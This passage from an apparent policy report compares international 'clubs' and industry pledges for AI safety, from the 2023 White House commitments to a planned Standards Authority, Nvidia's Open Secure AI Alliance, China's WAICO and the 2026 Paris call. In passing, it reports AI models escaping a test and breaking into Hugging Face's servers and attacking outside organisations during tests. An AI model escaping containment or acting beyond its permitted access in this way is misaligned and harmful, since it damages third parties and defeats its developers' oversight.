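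None of the five clubs clearly ended a universal negotiation that was making progress. The founders of the counterfeiting agreement turned away from two universal bodies, as critics of exclusive clubs would predict, but those bodies were already deadlocked. The five cases are some evidence against the stronger version of the critics' case. They are not decisive, because a club could also prevent a universal negotiation from starting, which would leave no record. Bank capital rules may be an example. Without the Basel Committee, governments might have given the task to the IMF or done nothing.

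### Clubs that few people remember

People who propose a new club usually cite the Basel banking accords or the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, because those clubs spread. This comparison includes the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement only because its failure was so public. Most failed clubs attract little notice, so a sample made up mainly of well-known clubs will make small groups look more successful than they are.

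In a hypothetical example, governments set up 40 clubs and ten of them spread widely. If historians write about eight of those ten but only two of the other 30, then 80% of the clubs they describe will have spread widely, compared with 25% of all 40.

One example is the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. From 1995 the 29 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, most of them rich, negotiated rules to protect foreign investors and hoped that developing countries would sign up later. Campaigners published a leaked draft in 1997, France withdrew in October 1998 and the talks ended that December. The founders of the counterfeiting agreement nonetheless began a very similar process less than ten years later, and their draft also leaked.

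Other clubs continue to exist but make little progress towards their goals. The political scientist Julia Gray called these zombies. She examined international economic organisations founded since the Second World War and reported in 2018 that nearly 40% were zombies and only about half were functioning as intended. Many of the zombies were regional trade bodies with few resources, so the share may be lower among clubs of rich countries. Even so, it is a better guide to a new club's chances than the history of the Montreal Protocol.

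The bias also makes it harder to tell which design features matter. Only one of the five, the counterfeiting agreement, failed outright, so every feature it lacked looks essential, including a penalty for outsiders. A wider sample would include clubs that penalised outsiders and still didn't spread, such as the WTO's procurement agreement, which has stayed small although it shuts non-members out of public contracts.

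## How AI companies and their customers have responded

AI companies' main safety pledges are recent and few, so the table lists them together, whether or not they spread. Most of its names and dates for 2023 and 2024 come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which also examines whether companies kept their promises.

### Who joined and who stayed out

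| Scheme | First members | Later members | Notable companies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI; July 2024: Apple | xAI |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | May 2024: Amazon, Meta | xAI |
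| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul | May 2024: 16 companies, including the six Forum members, Cohere, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu | By early 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | DeepSeek |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | August 2025: 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | Open to any provider | Meta refused; xAI signed only the safety chapter |
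| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | The same six attended the December meeting | Amazon, Microsoft |

The 2023 White House list more than doubled in two months, which looks like the spread that supporters of small clubs predict, but signing required very little of the companies. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the first seven promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts. The pledge included no inspections or penalties.

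The administration also changed the terms before the second group signed. In July the promises applied to models more powerful than any yet released, which most smaller developers would never have built. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. That threshold can cover every company, whereas one based on the industry's most powerful models excludes most of them, as Hassabis intends.

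In 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that smaller competitors feared the rules then under discussion would help OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller companies couldn't afford to comply. Cohere still signed the White House commitments that September, and later the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Its record fits Gruber's account of members who join without approving, but Cohere may instead have agreed with what it signed and objected only to the rules planned for later.

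The EU code had the most open drafting process of the five. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on drafts written by independent experts. The EU's AI Act already imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, and signing the code gave them a simpler way to show that they complied. Meta still refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Like the timber companies that rejected the Forest Stewardship Council, Meta objected to the terms of a standard that it had been free to help shape.

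Amazon and Microsoft may be absent from the 2026 accord because they were not involved when the White House arranged it, rather than because they refused to join. Both had signed all four earlier pledges or joined the bodies behind them.

### Whether later signatories did less

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered these for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

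The companies that signed in July 2023 did better on all eight commitments than those that signed in September. The table shows average published scores for six of the eight commitments and for all 30 questions.

| Commitment | July 2023 signatories | September 2023 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information about risks | 75% | 38% |
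| Protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft | 38% | 13% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 97% |
| Publishing reports on models | 76% | 61% |
| All 30 questions | 69% | 45% |

The near-tie on marking content means little, because many companies received full scores simply for having no audio or image models. Excluding that commitment widens the overall gap from 24 points to 28. The paper also gives Palantir two conflicting scores for protecting model weights, and using the lower one would reduce the September group's score on that measure to zero.

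Lack of time doesn't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Apple had only five months, which makes its 13% harder to interpret. Some promises also made little sense for some of the later companies. For example, a company that mostly uses other developers' models has little reason to promise to guard model weights. But Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI all develop models, and they averaged only 46%. Small budgets can't be the whole reason either, since IBM and Nvidia are very large companies and both scored lower than any member of the Frontier Model Forum.

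Wang and colleagues think the first companies to sign the White House commitments were probably already closer to meeting them. The White House started with companies that already tested their models, so the first group's higher scores may reflect how the White House chose them more than anything they did after signing.

Forum membership divides the companies even more clearly. The six members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six were also among the first seven White House signatories, so the effects of signing early and of joining the Forum are hard to separate. Only Inflection did one without the other. It signed in July 2023, never joined the Forum and scored 37%. This suggests that signing early was not enough to produce a high score, although Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

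A small part of the Forum's lead comes from how the researchers scored companies. Companies got credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks and restricts who can join. All six Forum members got this credit and only one other company did, which accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap between the groups.

That scoring rule contains a good argument for exclusivity. A developer that finds a way round its own safeguards might tell five competitors in confidence but would be foolish to tell hundreds of organisations. All 16 companies belonged to a much larger consortium run by the US government, and Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that its members exchanged such information there. The argument supports a closed channel for dangerous findings, but it doesn't require that a closed group write the standard or award the certificates.

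On the public evidence, later signatories complied less. But the study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show that the pledge changed what either group did. Its scores also depend on what companies disclose, so a company with good security that disclosed little about it would score badly.

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a policy explaining when they would consider a model too dangerous to develop or release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025. Ten of the 16 founding signatories had one, and so did Magic and Nvidia, two of the four companies that joined later. Four later signatories are too few to show a difference between the two groups.

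Early members can also drop a practice they helped establish. Anthropic, the second-highest scorer in the White House study, decided in 2026 not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls this a first for a major model. The testing was voluntary, so the institute could not require it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

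Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is the closest thing so far to Hassabis's proposal. The companies were already discussing it before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it and the order stalled. The White House then told the three companies to agree on industry standards before the government took a larger role. This account comes from 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.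 Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft order lacked support inside the administration, so the two executives' opposition may not be the only reason it stalled.

If their opposition did matter, the result was awkward for critics of exclusive standards. Without the order, there was no federal body whose officials could insist on a fair process, and the three companies were left to design the authority by themselves.

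The working group has four main tasks in mind for it:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer releases a model;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- approving the auditors who check on developers.

The third would address a weakness in the 2023 pledge, which Wang and colleagues found so vague that they had to write their own criteria for what counted as keeping it. The fourth resembles the designation of credit rating agencies. How much competition it allowed would depend on whether the authority published its criteria.

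The group had not decided whether the authority should run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some in the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

Membership was also undecided. The authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. These companies could come under the standard later if their models became powerful enough, and they would then have to meet requirements they had not helped write. India feared being in the same position when the nuclear exporters changed their rules.

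The candidates for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Safety researchers Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Several board members like these could restrain the founders only if the members had power over the standard and the founders couldn't easily replace them.

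The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, reported that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The last firm reports date from that week, and none described any enforcement powers. A later claim that the authority opened in October is unconfirmed. There is no certificate yet for outsiders to want or resent, so Hassabis's forecast about prestige remains untested.

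Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a narrower, legally binding agreement to probe each other's models for weaknesses, with a guarantee that neither will keep the other's data. The arrangement resembles the inspections nuclear operators carry out on one another, except that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. It would cover models already on sale, so it could find a fault but would not delay a release.

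### A wider accord with weaker terms

Five days after the report on the Standards Authority, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta and Nvidia were among them, although their chief executives had opposed the draft order. The terms help to explain why. According to the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the accord is 308 words long and asks each company to:

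- monitor its models during training and use;
- give an internal team the power to verify its safety controls;
- submit to an outside auditor;
- put a board committee in charge of the process.

The accord named no auditors, set no deadlines and included no penalties. It also gave signatories no exclusive benefit, so it is not a club in the sense used here.

AI Central argues that the accord favours its signatories anyway. All six already had safety teams and board oversight, and the accord says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress did so, other companies would have to build what the six already had. Salop and Scheffman described this mechanism. But AI Central is a commentator with a settled view of the big labs, and the accord's duties are much lighter than a month of testing before each release. A law could also exempt small developers, as Hassabis's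 plan does.

The accord has since become somewhat more specific. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force overseeing the accord adopted a charter in October. On 3 December its members met the six companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, and agreed on dates, which Reuters lists from the White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for stopping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

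Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the new deadlines don't change that. A company that misses one will face embarrassment at most. But the deadlines allow more public checking than the 2023 pledge did, since anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31.

Downs and colleagues advised starting with the keenest members. The accord did roughly the opposite, beginning with terms that even reluctant companies would sign and then adding deadlines. The Standards Authority would follow their advice more closely, because its three founders have all called for common standards. If the six companies meet their first deadlines and accept harder ones next year, starting with a broad membership will look better than the theory suggests.

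The two efforts could also conflict. The accord's signatories need auditors by the end of December, but the body that would approve them may not exist by then. Each company will therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as bond issuers chose their rating agencies, and may be reluctant to give up a lenient one later.

Companies have also kept signing up to less demanding statements. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles brought industry figures together in September. Attending committed the companies to very little. Under the principles, developers and the businesses using their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The National reports that the principles are not meant to shape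 future regulation.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance is the closest thing to a rival body. Nvidia announced it on 27 July 2026, and the non-profit Linux Foundation now runs it. It began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. Its members include Microsoft, Adobe, Cisco and the French developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

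The alliance's first proposal was a set of guidelines for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) explains that organisations would report incidents and near misses to the alliance in confidence. The alliance would analyse each report, warn anyone affected and look for recurring failures across its members. It would then base its recommendations on real incidents instead of advice from companies with security products to sell. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and anyone can comment on the draft online.

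The dates don't fit the explanation that the founders formed the alliance because they had been shut out of something. Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July, but it had not been put into practice, and the press did not report the three companies' talks until September. A more immediate cause was OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face and several security firms then helped write rules for reporting such incidents.

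Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that officials and legislators were discussing new laws for both open and closed models, and that Nvidia also wanted "to get ahead of the conversation". The alliance grew partly out of an open letter in which more than 200 companies asked the White House to support open-source AI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). So the founders were reacting partly to rules they expected, and a law for all developers would have worried them as much as an exclusive standard. The alliance is hard to describe as outsiders uniting against insiders, because OpenAI and Google had signed the letter too. Microsoft helped to found the Frontier Model Forum and belongs to the alliance, and Amazon, another Forum member, has given the alliance software.

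The alliance could still become a rival to the Standards Authority in incident reporting, because the Authority also plans rules for it. If the two schemes stayed separate, both would be less complete. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the best-known incidents of the summer, so a register without those companies would miss many problems at their source, while one used only by the labs would lack their victims' accounts.

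Despite its name, the alliance doesn't admit everyone. Weatherford said in October that the Linux Foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants and that some organisations might not be welcome. Under this report's definitions, membership is by approval, though anyone may help write the guidelines.

That queue of applicants is the best evidence so far from the AI industry that companies will apply to join a selective body when no law requires it. It should be discounted somewhat, because the number comes from the company that started the alliance, which gave it when asked whether the alliance was merely symbolic. Members also don't have to submit a model to anyone or delay a release, so a company can list its name beside Nvidia's while committing to very little. We would learn more from how many members report incidents that embarrass them.

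### Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the antitrust objection

Meta and Nvidia have signed safety pledges but resisted measures that someone else could enforce. Meta signed the White House commitments in 2023, joined the Forum in 2024 and signed the accord in 2026. Nvidia signed both White House documents and the Seoul commitments. Among enforceable measures, Meta resisted the EU code, and both companies resisted the draft executive order.

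Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that labs already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes new regulation and calls warnings of human extinction unscientific, but he has also said that any lab that can't contain its experiments should shut down. Both also have commercial reasons for these views. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and would lose sales if testing slowed those developers down. Meta has published many of its models for anyone to download, and it can't withdraw a downloaded model that later fails a test.

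Elon Musk's xAI is outside the Forum but has signed the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the EU code and the 2026 accord. Musk also endorsed Amodei's call to slow down and proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release. xAI may have thought the Forum offered little that it lacked. Because a company can support a standard without wanting to join the group behind it, counting members will understate support.

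Besides warning about barriers to entry, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said that AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation could look like they were "moat digging", according to Fladgate. On 30 September, his agency confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. According to AI Central, that investigation concerns how the companies contained their agents and disclosed incidents, so it is not evidence that officials consider a standards body illegal.

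The antitrust risk gives the Standards Authority's founders a reason to open it to others, so Ferguson's suspicion may do more to widen participation than Gomez's essay did. A 2004 American law lowers the damages a standards body faces in antitrust cases if it gives notice of its work, lets affected parties take part and balances their interests. The protection covers the body but not its member companies. Three competitors who drafted rules in private would struggle to qualify. Their standards body would have a better chance if it consulted Meta, Cohere and the open-model developers.

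### What buyers, insurers and public agencies ask for

No one offers a "Frontier Lab" certificate, so the closest substitute customers can ask for is ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Like ISO 14001, it is open to any organisation.

Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. No law required certification, so they presumably expected business customers to value it. Microsoft has written the standard into its requirements for some suppliers of AI services, much as Ford and General Motors did with ISO 14001 in 1999. If other large buyers do the same, certification could spread through supply chains even if it carries no prestige.

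But a buyer can learn little about whether a model is safe from a certificate for procedures. In July 2026, a year and a half after announcing its certificate, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside organisations during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One case doesn't show that certified companies are no safer on average, and the certificate may not have covered those tests. The case still resembles that of Target, which had passed its payment security assessment shortly before the theft.

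Some large customers have also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, including BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, which were all members by its second week. Early warning of attacks is more useful to them than a label on a model, because a bank that learns how an agent stole credentials elsewhere can check its own systems the same day. If other buyers have the same priorities, a standards body would attract them more by sharing information about attacks than by giving developers a prestigious title.

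Insurers could make a certificate almost a requirement, as the nuclear industry's own insurer did. They have started by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A business that loses this cover may have to buy it separately, and the new insurer can demand an audit first. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began in 2025 to combine a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. A developer with a poor audit would then pay more for cover or be unable to get it, whether or not it belonged to a standards group. But insurers have little data on AI accidents, so they can't yet tell which requirements reduce claims.

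Public agencies are the customers best able to set a purchasing condition and keep to it. US federal guidance from December 2025 requires agencies that buy large language models to include contract terms on accuracy and political neutrality and to ask for basic documentation. The guidance does not require a safety certificate, although an agency could add that requirement.

The British government's £100 million Sovereign AI procurement scheme, which held its first competitions in September, omits the usual requirements on turnover and past contracts so that start-ups can compete. Its managers would have good reason not to ask for a frontier certificate that only a few large American companies could hold, because that would defeat the scheme's purpose. A voluntary test that small British companies could take would suit them much better.

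## How governments outside the leading AI group have responded

Besides choosing their own suppliers, governments can close their markets to another country's AI products or refuse to sell it chips and models. Several proposals since 2023 would use these restrictions to spread a safety standard.

### Trade and model access as leverage

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues proposed a detailed plan of this kind in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would found an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI. It would certify whole jurisdictions (in most cases, countries) and leave each government to license and supervise its own developers. Certified countries would then ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods had AI in their supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialised chips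 to uncertified countries. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so each country that joined would increase the penalty for staying out, much as in Baldwin's domino theory.

Aviation already works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and American regulators restrict flights by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short.

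The import ban is closer to Nordhaus's climate tariff than Hassabis's plan is, because it would apply to ordinary goods, and to more of them as more manufacturers used AI. It would also become harder to enforce as AI use spread, because a customs officer can't tell from a washing machine whether its maker used AI to design it. A careful company could lose its export markets because of its government's failings, but that would give it a reason to lobby for better rules at home. Any government could qualify by changing its laws and enforcing them.

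Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a related proposal in the *Financial Times* in 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a US-led international forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would enforce compliance by controlling access to frontier models and markets. Axios likens the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but nearly every country belongs to that agency and no single country leads it. Much of the forum's leverage would come from models sold by American companies, including OpenAI.

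Refusing a country access to models works only if it can't get similar ones elsewhere, and several Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. The threat alone can also drive customers away. After the US government's order against Anthropic in June, Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said that countries cut off from advanced models could be in "an extremely vulnerable position", SecurityWeek reported. The European Commission had already announced measures that month to support European AI.

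G7 leaders met AI executives for a private lunch at Évian, France, on 17 June, days after the order. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) repeats a CNBC report, based on an unnamed source, that Dario Amodei told the leaders that countries should cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and components, and should exclude China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards, but he declined to comment publicly.

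The executives may not all have wanted the same thing. OpenAI told reporters that Altman had asked for a forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". China would probably not accept standards from a coalition that had excluded it. Trager's plan would at least let China try to earn a certificate, while a coalition that excludes China by name would give it no comparable goal.

### Enforcement and the choice of founders

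In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026), Tom Wheeler objected that the executives' offer at Évian lacked enforcement. He advised G7 leaders to accept it only if governments and civil society help write the standards and governments enforce them. Otherwise, he wrote, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He cites the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee as precedents, but wrongly credits G7 leaders with creating the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis.

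Wheeler also wants the standards to cover how AI companies treat competitors, for example whether a company that controls computing power lets others use it. This would address Andrew Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry. But Wheeler is asking for wider participation, a broader scope and real enforcement, each of which makes agreement harder.

Others would make agreement easier by inviting fewer countries. Moisés Naím, a journalist and former Venezuelan trade minister, argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2009 that large international negotiations had stopped producing results. He recommended inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. Frontier AI seems well suited to this approach because American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable models, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply much of what is needed to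 make the best chips.

The history of AI summits gives the argument some support. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which admitted 100 people from 30 countries, with the French summit in February 2025, which had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS says the larger size made consensus "much more difficult".

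By Naím's criterion, however, China should be one of the first countries invited. The coalition proposed at Évian would include Italy and Canada but exclude China, the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier. Its supporters could answer that the coalition's members control the supply of advanced chips and can put pressure on China from outside. Whether that pressure works depends on how soon China can make comparable chips itself.

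### China's own organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members.

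China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the organisation in July 2025, before Évian and before Hassabis published his plan, so neither can have prompted it. The signing came a month after Évian and two days after the plan. Countries' exclusion from earlier initiatives may have helped the organisation attract members. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries had taken part in all of them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise writes that only a few states are continuously active in the main initiatives.

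China also objected to US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, which began in 2022 and had little to do with safety standards. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a China-led programme, says that export controls and "technological blockades" leave less room for cooperation. China would therefore have had a reason to build its own organisation even if every Western safety group had admitted it.

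Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements. They scored each for breadth, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The formalisation score, out of 5, counts how many of these a body has: a published charter, a permanent office, its own budget, rules for voting and a settled list of members. They also rated how strongly each body's founding text emphasised certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these ratings into an index:

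orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that emphasised only rights and safety would score −2. The table gives the scores for seven of the 15 cases.

| Body or agreement | Who may join | Breadth | Formalisation | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | 1 | +2.0 |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | Any state | 1.00 | 3 | 0.0 |
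| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | 3 | +1.0 |
| Bletchley summit | Invited states | 0.60 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States with shared values | 0.40 | 4 | −1.5 |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | States with shared values | 0.30 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | 0.25 | 3 | −1.0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the only standing organisation that is open to all states, sets no test of political values and puts development first. Their orientation scores support this less strongly than they appear to. The index adds three ratings and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 and seem to lean towards sovereignty and development. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1. China's 2023 initiative on AI governance, which they place in the same part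 of the map as WAICO, scores +1.5, and half a point is the smallest difference that a single rating can make. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the team has not formally tested whether other people would give the same scores.

The breadth score measures who may join, which can be very different from who does join. WAICO scores 1.00, but its 29 founders are about 15% of the UN's members. The Bletchley summit scores 0.60, although its declaration had almost as many signatories.

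The UN and UNESCO cases each score 3 for formalisation, and the 11 cases that are not open to every state average 2.9. This is a rough comparison, but openness doesn't seem to prevent a body from being well organised, with a budget and voting rules. A body can have both and still demand little of its members.

Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that few WAICO members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies. At least two founders, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement and, two months later, a statement organised by European leaders. Some founders evidently don't think they have to choose a side.

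WAICO is a rival forum, but there is little sign yet of a rival safety standard. Xinhua's account of the agreement describes broad aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but no tests or requirements for models. A ministry that wants help training engineers could join WAICO and still ask its suppliers for an American certificate.

### Middle powers and the September statement

Countries that are neither superpowers nor home to a leading AI company have discussed acting together. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa in the week of the Évian lunch. Speakers there wanted a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China and possibly led by Canada. One policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because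 Canada doesn't have the right chips. Another speaker said that staff at American AI companies distrusted their own government and so privately hoped that middle powers would act. Both remarks were anonymous, and the second was hearsay.

Middle powers can withhold access to their own customers. By Hagen and Schneider's reasoning, they would need to act in large numbers, because a small group that restricted American models would face retaliation from the United States, which has a much bigger market.

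*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Carney later spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked Evan Solomon, his minister for AI, whether Canada was leading that effort, he pointed to domestic legislation instead. Canada has also supported almost every other available arrangement, apparently including an American-led one. This is a sensible precaution because Canada can't tell which arrangements will last.

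A larger group issued a public demand, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 signatories. One was the president of the European Commission, so the count matches the 21 countries in The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026). The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

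The statement calls for:

- mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation of advanced models;
- common standards and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents;
- access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations for countries in every region;
- UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities.

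More than 20 countries issued a joint statement calling for binding safety measures on frontier AI, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The statement itself is not binding and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. Few of the signatories have a frontier developer, so the tests they want would mostly burden other countries' companies.

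The outsiders who signed were asking for universal rules, as Gomez's talk of a coordinated global response might suggest, rather than admission to an American club. But no such club was open to them, so their choice is weaker evidence of their preferences than if they had turned down a real offer of membership that included access to models.

Britain has chosen the G20 as its forum, which includes both the United States and China. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the group in 2027, and has offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It comes closer to Naím's criterion than the G7 does because China and India are members. But the G20 decides by consensus, so either the United States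 or China could block an agreement, and most smaller states have no seat of their own.

### The Paris call

Any government or company can endorse the Paris call for AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers joined the meeting that produced it, either in person in Paris or by video.

Press reports differ on who signed the declaration. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, citing the French president's office, lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Some reports mention seven companies because seven attended the meeting. Four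 representatives of civil society also signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for his organisation LawZero.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises the commitments. Developers promise to disclose their models' known capabilities and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut the models down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories will also publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository.

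*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks means of enforcement. The Élysée's announcement set out no timetable or penalties. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised. The promise therefore requires nothing of a developer whose national authorities have set or recognised no standards, while a developer operating in the EU already has legal duties.

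The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but none of the four governments was among the signatories. Macron still claimed "commitments from everyone" in a post that NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

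Cohere's signature fits Gomez's position, since the call involves governments, researchers and smaller developers as well as the largest labs. But it is weak evidence, because Cohere has signed most of the pledges open to it. More importantly, BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

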